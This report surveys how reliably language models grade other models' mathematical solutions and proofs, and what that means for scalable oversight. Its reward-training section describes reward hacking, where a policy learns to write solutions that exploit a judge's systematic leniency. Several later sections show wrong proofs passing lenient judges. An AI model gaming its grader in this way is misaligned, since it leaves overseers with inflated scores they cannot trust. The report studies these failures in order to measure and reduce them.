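# Language models as graders of other models' mathematics: how reliable they are and what this shows about scalable oversight

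## How one model grades another's mathematics

Researchers and AI developers now routinely use one large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to grade another, usually smaller, model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. These problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad proofs. The model that writes the solutions is the *policy*, and the model that accepts, rejects or scores them is the *judge*, or grader. Judges are cheaper and faster than mathematicians, but they make mistakes. Mathematics is a good place to study those mistakes because an answer key, an expert or a proof-checking program can often establish afterwards whether the judge was right, which nobody can do for much of the work that people hope to hand to AI systems.

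*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, a kennel has three German Shepherds, which each eat 5 kilograms of food a day, and two bulldogs, which each eat 3. The task is to find how much food the dogs need in a week. A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave this solution: the shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms, the bulldog eats 3 × 7 = 21, and the total is 35 + 21 = 56. The correct total is (3 × 5 + 2 × 3) × 7 = 147. The solution counts only one dog of each breed, but its arithmetic is right, so a judge that checked only the arithmetic would accept it.

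The judge receives the problem, the solution and an instruction as text. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a very simple prompt. It gives the judge the role of a grade-school maths teacher, supplies the question and the response, and ends with "Is the response correct? Answer Yes or No only." Software then measures how strongly the judge favours "Yes" over "No" as its next word.

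A developer can use such verdicts to measure a model's performance by reporting the share of its solutions that the judge accepts. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses a judge called ProofAutoGrader to score 14 public models on olympiad-style proofs, and recommends that humans also check the grading wherever the grade of an individual solution has to be right. A developer can also use the verdicts as a reward in training, which makes the model being trained more likely to write whatever the judge accepts. *QED-Nano* (2026) uses a judge's marks to train a model to prove hard theorems. The model has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards.

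### Answers, proofs and what the judge gets to see

If the developer has the reference answer, a program can mark a final answer by comparing the two, for example 56 with 147. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses symbolic matching for mathematics and turns to a judge only where the reference answer is a verbal description that no matching program can handle. A grader can't mark a proof by its conclusion, because every attempt to prove, say, that there are infinitely many primes ends with the same sentence. It has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before. Proof graders often score on a scale, such as the 0 to 7 used at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with a marking scheme that allots points to the stages of an argument.

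A *reference-free* judge sees only the problem and the solution. A *reference-based* judge also sees the correct answer, a model solution or a marking scheme. On the kennel problem, a judge with the reference needs only to notice that 56 is not 147, while a judge without it more or less has to solve the problem. More reference material does not always help. When the *QED-Nano* team added a model proof to the marking scheme, their grader did slightly worse, and they left the proof out. A bigger difficulty is that reference material is missing where grading is most useful. The grading method in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) needs both a marking scheme and a model solution, which competition organisers write anyway but the referee of a new theorem does not have.

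A correct final answer can also come from a bad argument. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is right, but the method is invalid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and classifies such cases in the output of a small policy trained on final answers alone. The most common type was an algebraic step made without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. The paper uses "miracle steps" for solutions in which the working is confused and the correct value then appears without justification. The policy may have recalled these values from memory, because when the researchers made it answer such problems with no working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time.

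Some hidden errors matter less. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 model solutions that had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of them. The other errors were in side claims or in lines of thought that the model had dropped or repaired, or were slips too small to change the conclusion. The two samples differ too much to compare their rates, but both leave open whether a solution with a right answer and a faulty step counts as correct. That has to be decided before anyone can measure how often a judge errs.

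### Where the true verdicts come from

To tell whether a judge has made a mistake, researchers need a verdict they treat as correct, called the *gold label*. It comes from an answer key, an expert or a formal proof checker, all of which are sometimes wrong.

Answer keys tend to contain more errors when the problems are harder. For GSM8K, contractors solved problems again without seeing the original solutions, and after repairs they still disagreed on 1.7% of those they rechecked. The research group Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that can take specialists hours or days, on June 12, 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that 135 of 350 problems were revised and 12 removed. In that paper's own project, the problem authors corrected four more answers while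 the organisers were evaluating models, and three of the corrections were to the answer that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A judge that accepted those three answers would have been marked wrong under the old key.

The software that compares a model's answer with the answer key makes errors of its own, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and cites an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that had been rewritten but were mathematically identical to the reference.

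The gold label for a proof usually comes from a mathematician who has read it, but mathematicians disagree about grades. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), several people graded a subset of the answers to research-level problems on a four-step scale. They gave the same score in 56.2% of cases and came within one point in 89.6%. Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste, but in the university course studied in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), human graders often disagreed because one of them had missed an error.

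Researchers try to make expert grades more reliable in different ways. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) asks its experts only whether a proof is correct, lets them abstain, and provides an "uncertain" flag, which they used on fewer than 3% of proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of the solutions from 0 to 7 and discussed differences of more than one point. They could also consult an AI-generated judgment before finalising a grade, which probably saved time but makes the reference grades somewhat less independent of the AI graders they are meant to test. *The Open Proof Corpus* also gave its experts machine-written summaries, but its team found no significant difference in the experts' agreement with the summarising model before and after the summaries were introduced.

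Lean is a programming language for proofs, and its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that each step follows from fixed rules, so no reader has to. The kernel certifies a proof of the *formal* statement, but somebody had to translate the problem into that statement. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked proof that the statement was defective. Many of the traps are mundane. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives zero. A translator who forgets either rule may end up with a different problem. One combinatorics statement had hypotheses that nothing could satisfy, which made its conclusion trivially provable.

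The checking software can also be at fault. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a proof appear to succeed when no finished theorem had passed the kernel, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. For ordinary purposes, a Lean proof is still the strongest gold label available, provided the problem was translated into Lean correctly. Epoch AI attached that condition to a newer benchmark of 68 formalized problems, 18 of which were translated by AI.

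### Counting a judge's errors

A judge's verdict matches the gold label when the judge accepts a correct solution or rejects a wrong one. There are two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a correct solution that the judge rejects, and a *false positive* is a wrong solution that the judge accepts. Mang and colleagues, like Cobbe and colleagues before them, instead use "false positive" for a solution that reaches the right answer by unsound reasoning, regardless of any judge's verdict. In this report, the term always has the first meaning. "Wrong" is defined by the gold label, so it means a wrong answer if the label comes from an answer key and a failed argument if it comes from an expert reading a proof.

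How much an acceptance is worth depends on the policy as well as on the judge. Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems, and a judge accepts 95% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. That sounds like a decent judge. Over 1,000 solutions it produces these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Wrong solutions | 140 | 560 | 700 |
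| Total | 425 | 575 | 1,000 |

Of the 425 accepted solutions, 285 are correct, or about 67%. The share is this low because the judge had many more wrong solutions than correct ones to grade. If the same judge graded a policy that is right 80% of the time, 95% of the accepted solutions would be correct, compared with 20% for a policy that is right 5% of the time.

The table also shows why a raw pass rate is misleading. The judge passes 42.5% of the solutions from a policy that solves 30% of the problems. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend an old correction from medical screening. It subtracts the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts from the raw pass rate, then divides the result by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong solutions. Here that gives (0.425 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.30.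 Both acceptance rates have to come from a sample with gold labels. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled solutions narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. The correction assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the policy being tested as on that sample. If a new policy's wrong solutions are more convincing than those in the sample, the corrected score will be too high.

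Studies of judges summarize the four counts with a single number, but they do not all use the same one. These are the usual ones, with their values for the example.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Youden index (J) | Share of correct solutions accepted minus share of wrong solutions accepted | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected; equal to (J + 1)/2 | 0.875 |
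| Matthews coefficient | Correlation between verdict and gold label, from −1 to 1 | 0.70 |
| AUC | Chance that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing | Needs scores |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Agreement between two sets of marks on a scale such as 0–7, corrected for chance, with each disagreement weighted by the square of the gap | Needs marks |

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for J. A judge scales the true gap between two policies by J, so in the example, a policy that solves 10 percentage points more of the problems than another would appear to solve only 7.5 points more. J also stays the same when the mix of correct and wrong solutions changes, unlike plain accuracy and the Matthews coefficient. For the policy that is right 5% of the time, the same judge's Matthews coefficient drops from 0.70 to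 0.38. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

However, J doesn't show how a judge's errors divide between rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones. A judge that accepts 75% of correct solutions and no wrong ones also has a J of 0.75, and everything it accepts is correct. Anyone who plans to act on the acceptances needs to know both error rates.

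AUC is included because many judges return a probability, and the developer has to choose the cut-off. The default is usually 0.5, which can be far too lenient. In a question-answering experiment in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a reference-free judge with 9 billion parameters accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers at that setting, many of them wrong. The researchers then raised the cut-off until judges accepted only 50% or 35%. Changing the cut-off changes both error rates and usually J, but not AUC, which depends only on how the judge ranks the solutions. A judge with a respectable AUC can therefore still accept most wrong solutions if nobody has adjusted the cut-off.

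### From verdict to reward

When the verdict serves as a reward, its effect depends on how it compares with the verdicts on other attempts at the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method based on this idea. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and most openly published reasoning models now use it in some form. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the judge scores each one. The training software then calculates each solution's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the solution's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that solution again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

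If the judge accepts one solution in a group of eight (score 1) and rejects the other seven (score 0), the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the accepted solution gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.35, or about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted solution gets about 0.35 and the rejected one gets about −2.5. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven; dividing by eight gives 2.65 and 0.38.) If all eight get the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. In a group of *n*, a lone accepted solution gets (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is almost 8 for the groups of 64 used in the original *DeepSeekMath* runs.

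Rare acceptances therefore carry the most weight, and on hard problems they may well be errors. Suppose the policy cannot solve a problem at all, and the judge from the example accepts 20% of wrong solutions at random. In about 83% of groups of eight, the judge will accept at least one wrong solution, and training will push the policy to imitate it.

If the judge's errors are systematic, the policy may learn to produce solutions that trigger them. *Reward hacking* is a rise in reward that comes from these errors rather than from better solutions. The reward curve goes up either way, so researchers detect reward hacking by also scoring the policy's solutions against gold labels during training.

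Gold labels can also be used to measure how well judge-based training works. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the improvement over a baseline from training on gold labels that another method achieves. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the untrained policy solved 72.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training with the answer key raised this to 76.9%, and training with a reference-free judge raised it to 76.8%, so the judge recovered about 98% of the gap. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the corresponding scores were 9.4%, 13.1% and 10.8%, a recovery of only 38%. On the 2024 exam, the judge-trained policy beat the key-trained one, for a recovery of 168%. Each year's exam has only 30 questions and the scores differ by a few points, so these two ratios are mostly noise. The measure is unreliable whenever the full gap is small.

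Using a model as a grader is one method of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Other methods include debate, in which a critic argues against a solution before the judge decides, and weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model on labels or rewards from a weaker one.

### Why researchers expected checking to be easier than solving

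Most hopes for scalable oversight rest on the belief that checking work takes less skill than producing it. Some mathematics fits this belief. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Cobbe and colleagues cited this kind of asymmetry when they trained the first well-known *verifiers* for mathematics, models that read a solution and return the probability that it is correct. They wrote that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general".

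"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (2021) used a model to write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer matched the key, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time the first model wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding the verifier improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

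Two details of that study were less comforting. A small verifier paired with a large solver did better than a large verifier paired with a small solver, but the researchers suggested that the verifier might be relying on coarse heuristics instead of checking thoroughly. That explanation makes the result less encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a strong model with a weak one. Results also got worse when the verifier had more than about 400 candidates to choose from, because with enough attempts the solver was bound to produce wrong solutions that the verifier rated above the right ones.

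Two years later, an OpenAI team tried to make verifiers judge the reasoning itself. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual steps as good, bad or unclear, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A verifier trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, and it clearly beat a verifier trained on final answers alone. Because human labels were expensive, the team's smaller experiments used labels from the large verifier to train smaller ones, an early case of a strong model grading in place of people. *DeepSeekMath* later estimated that about 20% of the human labels were wrong.

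Lightman and colleagues also noted that, without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. This is in tension with the factoring example. A wrong multiplication is easy enough to find, but the kennel solution doesn't contain one. A judge without the answer key will notice that the other three dogs were left out only if it returns to the problem and works out what the total should include.

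## How closely judges agree with expert graders on proofs

The most direct way to test a judge is to have experts mark the same proofs and compare the marks. For ProofBench, the dataset behind *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, five experts with competition experience marked 435 solutions to 145 olympiad and undergraduate contest problems on a scale from 0 to 7. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all models from 2025, wrote the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions. The experts found about 85% of these schemes reasonable and used them as a guide, so a valid proof that used a different method could still earn full marks.

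### What a marking scheme is worth

Six models from 2024 and 2025 then marked the same solutions with different supporting material. The table gives each judge's mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its mark and the experts'.

| Judge | Nothing extra | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
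| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Most of the improvement in the judges' agreement with expert graders came from the marking scheme. DeepSeek-R1 graded very poorly without the scheme but came close to o3 with it. Adding a reference solution to the scheme made five of the six judges slightly worse, and *QED-Nano* reports a similar result for its own grader.

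Without a marking scheme and reference solution, the judges were too generous. o3 gave 0.9 points too much on average and 1.7 points too much to proofs worth 0 to 2, where over-marking did the most harm. It also gave good proofs, those worth 5 to 7, about 0.8 points less than when it had the scheme and reference. This narrowed the gap between its marks for bad and good proofs.

These results slightly overstate how well the judges grade, because the judges and the experts used the same marking scheme. When the researchers gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks moved away from the experts'. Some of the agreement is therefore about how to divide seven points rather than which steps are valid. Some judges' marks also depended on which model wrote the proof. Even with both kinds of material, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many and o3's proofs about the right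 mark, while o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low.

The team's final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with the marking scheme and reference solution and takes the median mark. Its mean absolute error was 0.93 points, and 78% of its marks were within one point of the experts'. Two experts marking the same proof independently came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

### Picking the best of sixteen proofs

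The same team also tested whether ProofGrader could pick good proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts marked all 464. ProofGrader and an o3 judge that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" then each picked one proof per problem. The experts' marks averaged 4.14 points for ProofGrader's picks and 2.48 for the o3 judge's. Always picking the proof with the highest expert mark would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed (4.14 − 2.48)/(4.62 − 2.48), or about 78%, of the gap between the o3 judge and the best possible picks.

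That percentage depends on a weak baseline, a judge that can only accept or reject a proof and so cannot rank the proofs it accepts. Some of the improvement therefore comes from having eight possible marks instead of two. But ProofGrader also beat a tournament in which o3 compared every pair of proofs, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 candidates, so avoiding ties does not explain all of the improvement.

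Selecting the best proof also doesn't require accurate marks, since a judge that over-marks every proof by two points still picks the right one. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants the best available proof, but it is weaker evidence that a particular proof with a high mark is correct. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 out of 7, so many were incomplete or wrong.

### Proofs with planted errors

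*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* built its test set, Trojan-Bench, by damaging correct proofs instead of using model-written ones, which contain whatever errors the models happen to make. The researchers took the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), chose a target mark at random, and edited the reference solution until the marking scheme called for that mark, producing 48 solutions. The paper's count of error types has 77 entries: 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction, 8 computational slips, 6 incomplete justifications, and 6 entries with no error.

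Two experts independently marked all 48 solutions, agreeing with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76, and then settled on consensus marks. The best of the 20 judge models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026), reached 0.69 when it was given the marking scheme and reference and 16 of its marks were averaged. GPT-5 reached 0.62 by majority vote. GPT-4o (2024) scored only 0.06 because it gave nearly every solution close to full marks. Without a scheme or reference, the best score was 0.53, from GPT-5 mini.

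The best agreement between a judge and the experts' consensus was 0.69, while the two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. With 48 solutions to six problems, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the comparison probably favours the judges, because the consensus should be more reliable than a single expert's grades, and because 0.69 is the best result from many combinations of model and method.

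The marking scheme had a different effect here than on ProofBench. The 14 judges tested both with and without the scheme and reference gave, on average, 1.5 points too many with them and 0.5 too few without them. Three of the weaker judges agreed less with the experts when they had the extra material. The most extreme case was Kimi K2.5's grading of a solution to Problem 6 that the experts had given a zero. Without the scheme, Kimi's 16 marks averaged 0.69, and it listed six major faults, including a misunderstanding of the central construction. With the scheme, it gave the solution 7 out of 7 all 16 times.

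The researchers think this happens because a scheme splits the grading into separate items, and weaker judges tick each item when the expected theorem or phrase appears, without marking down later steps that depend on an early error. The test set probably encourages this, because its damaged copies of the reference proof still contain most of the phrases the scheme mentions, whereas a model's own failed attempt often looks quite different. Trojan-Bench may therefore exaggerate the problem for ordinary marking, but it could be a good guide to what happens when a policy has learned what correct proofs look like without learning to write them.

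Stronger judges had a milder form of the same weakness. With the scheme and reference, Gemini 3 Pro marked perfect proofs correctly but gave proofs worth zero an average of 2.6 points.

### University-level proofs without a scheme

A harder task for reference-free judges is deciding whether a university-level proof is valid. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 888 model-written proofs of problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts read each proof to the end, even after finding a mistake, and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted valid and invalid proofs, and the Youden index (J), which is the first rate minus the second.

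| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 33.1% | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 44.8% | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 36.9% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 0.34 |
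| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 35.0% | 0.32 |

These numbers are poor, but the proofs were unusually hard to judge. The researchers had a 35-billion-parameter model check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. This excluded proofs that were obviously right or wrong, so the table shows how judges do on borderline cases. They would presumably do better on an ordinary mix of proofs.

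The judges differ partly in how strict they are. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost every valid proof and most of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. In nearly all of these wrong rejections, GPT-5.5 treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Of the invalid proofs GPT-5.5 accepted, 66% had errors of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and another 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument.

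A judge can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues used another model to check whether each judge's criticism matched the experts' analysis, and its results agreed with human assessment 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with a criticism that matched the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections would therefore have misled an author who tried to fix the proof.

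Other studies report more favorable figures. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 300 proof tasks from research papers in theoretical computer science, uses an automatic verifier that agreed with experts more than 90% of the time. That figure is an overall accuracy, so we can infer little from it about how many wrong proofs the verifier accepts. GPT-5.6 Pro solved 68% of the tasks. If 68% of the proofs in a sample are correct, a judge with 90% accuracy could accept up to 31% of the wrong ones, which is no better than GPT-5.5 did on the borderline proofs above.

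### Combining several verdicts

Combining marks from several runs of a judge reduces the noise in a single run, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. In ProofGrader, taking the median of five runs cut o3's mean absolute error from 0.98 for a typical run to 0.93, a small but useful improvement. On Trojan-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark all 16 times for 38 of the 48 solutions, and the majority vote was no more accurate than a single mark.

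The Trojan-Bench team therefore built MABGrader, which makes the judge consider marks that it would not have chosen. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model first writes the best justification it can. The same model then rates how fair a mark and its justification are, one mark at a time, for 16 rounds. The choice of which mark to rate next is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must divide coins between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that are still mostly untried. In round *t*, the software picks the mark *g* with the highest value of

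μ(*g*) + *c*√(2 ln *t* / *N*(*g*)),

where μ(*g*) is the mark's average rating so far, *N*(*g*) is the number of times the model has rated it, and *c* controls how much the search favours neglected marks.

The paper reports a 26.4% improvement in weighted kappa over ProofGrader's method, but this figure averages the relative gains of four judges, which varied widely. Compared with a majority vote using ProofGrader's prompt, the new method raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, already the best of the four, stayed at 0.66. The method seems to correct leniency more than it adds mathematical skill, since the average score Gemini 3 Pro gave to proofs worth zero fell from 2.6 points to 0.4. Because the method depends on reference material, it doesn't help with tasks like those in *AdvancedMathBench*.

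If judges err mainly by being too generous, a simpler correction is to grade each proof several times and use the harshest verdict. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge, ran it eight times on each proof, and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 held-out proofs, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only slightly, from 81.4% to 79.4%.

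Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea across different models in *Beyond Benchmarks*, using their evaluation platform, MathArena, to grade solutions to the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote every proof in a standard format. A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each proof against a scheme and could use code to check calculations. If the three marks were close, the lowest counted. Otherwise, each judge read all three evaluations and marked the proof again, and the lowest revised mark counted. The researchers chose the minimum because, in their experience, model judges tend to be too generous. Afterwards, they reviewed every solution by hand. The table gives the resulting scores as percentages of the available marks.

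| Author of the proofs | After human review | Jury | GPT-5.4 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |

All three judges scored GPT-5.4's proofs correctly, since the proofs were nearly perfect and left little room for scores that were too high. The judges diverged on the weaker proofs. The actual gap between the best and worst author was 48 percentage points, but it would have been 29 by Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores. GPT-5.4 alone judged as well as the jury, so taking the lowest of the judges' scores may have worked largely because that score usually came from the strictest competent judge.

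The jury's agreement with the human reviewers is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers read the jury's explanations while grading. For the two geometry problems, where some proofs ran to pages of algebra, they assumed the jury had found every relevant issue and concentrated on marking those issues consistently. If all three judges missed an error in one of these proofs, the human score would not have reflected it either. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the marking schemes, but the researchers found some too rigid and substantially rewrote most of them. Small problems of phrasing still misled the judges and were a major source of their disagreements with the reviewers.

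### Checking published papers

Newer models have since overtaken every judge named so far. Much of the evidence on these newer models comes from mathematicians who use them to look for mistakes in published work. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes AI checks of a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where GPT-5.6 Sol flagged that the proof of one theorem misdescribed certain transformations. According to its output, the theorem still seemed to hold. A co-author had noticed the same error a few months earlier.

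A larger study used GPT-6.1 Sol, which led MathArena's rankings in October 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of the study's mathematicians, summarizes the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. The model extracted the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and searched for explicit counterexamples. The findings were then verified and classified by severity. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking, and another 30% had a minor error with a simple repair. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, two (1.5%) had a major error.

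Gehrunger's preferred explanation for the drop is that authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. The other explanation Gehrunger offers is that more of the recent papers contain AI-generated arguments, whose errors may be harder for a model to spot. The two have opposite implications for how far to trust the newer papers, but the count of flagged errors is consistent with both.

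Confirming a judge's flags measures its *precision*, the share of reported errors that are real, but not its *recall*, the share of real errors that it reports. Suppose that Castillo-Ramirez used the AI to check 40 papers and confirmed errors in all five that it flagged. If only those five contained errors, the AI found them all, but if 20 did, it missed three-quarters of them. The faulty papers that pass without a flag are false positives in the sense that the judge wrongly accepts them. Castillo-Ramirez also notes that confirmed flags don't measure recall, and does not know how many mistakes the AI missed.

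This gap in the evidence will remain unless someone sets out to fill it, because checking the errors a model flags takes much less time than checking a whole paper. Castillo-Ramirez can verify a concrete counterexample in a few minutes, but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks, so people check only what was flagged. The same limit applies to any survey that counts the errors a model finds, including *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), which ran a GPT-5-based checker over published AI papers. Measuring missed errors requires papers whose errors are already known or were planted, as in Trojan-Bench.

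### When the expert is wrong

Peer reviewers had approved Castillo-Ramirez's faulty proof, so a test that treated published proofs as correct would have counted the AI's correct objection as a mistake. As judges improve, such errors in the reference labels account for more of the remaining disagreement. Dekoninck and colleagues found a clear case in BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models are asked to prove false statements. Its judge only decides whether a response claims a proof, changes the statement, admits failure or recognizes that the statement is false, without checking any mathematics. The judge and a human annotator agreed on 95 of 100 responses. A second look at the five disagreements showed that the human had been wrong in three.

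Correcting those labels cuts the judge's known errors from five to two. But this kind of review can only improve a judge's score, because researchers usually re-examine only the disagreements. If the judge and the human made the same mistake on one of the other 95 responses, the review would have missed it. Such shared errors are probably more common in proofs than in a task this simple, because experts and models can both miss the same gap in a plausible argument.

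## What it means for the judge to be stronger

Developers usually choose a judge that is stronger than the policy it grades. "Stronger" can mean that the judge has more parameters, solves more of the problems itself, or is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The last of these matters for the verdicts, but size and solving ability are easier to look up.

A model that is better at solving problems can be worse at judging solutions. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges a problem with two solutions and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. Qwen 2.5 72B was the best solver in the study, but it was a less accurate judge than Qwen 2.5 14B, which has a fifth as many parameters. The larger model scored 85% against 89% on GSM8K, 69% against 72% on multiple-choice problems, and 58% against 62% on competition problems. When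 exactly one of the two solutions was correct, the smaller model led by 9 to 13 percentage points.

### How the problem, the policy and the judge each matter

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both to write solutions and to judge them. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 2,347 mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad level, and to each of about 2,100 questions testing knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of solutions that were correct, averaged across all models. Every model then judged, without a reference, up to eight of each model's solutions to each problem, half of them correct where possible. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was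 correct.

In mathematics, judges accepted more correct solutions as problems got easier, but their acceptance of wrong solutions followed no consistent trend. This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a colour, and he has to pick one of those, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o, as judge, got 1/5 and rejected a correct solution from a model with 3 billion parameters. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a solving mistake like this in 39.1% of its false negatives.

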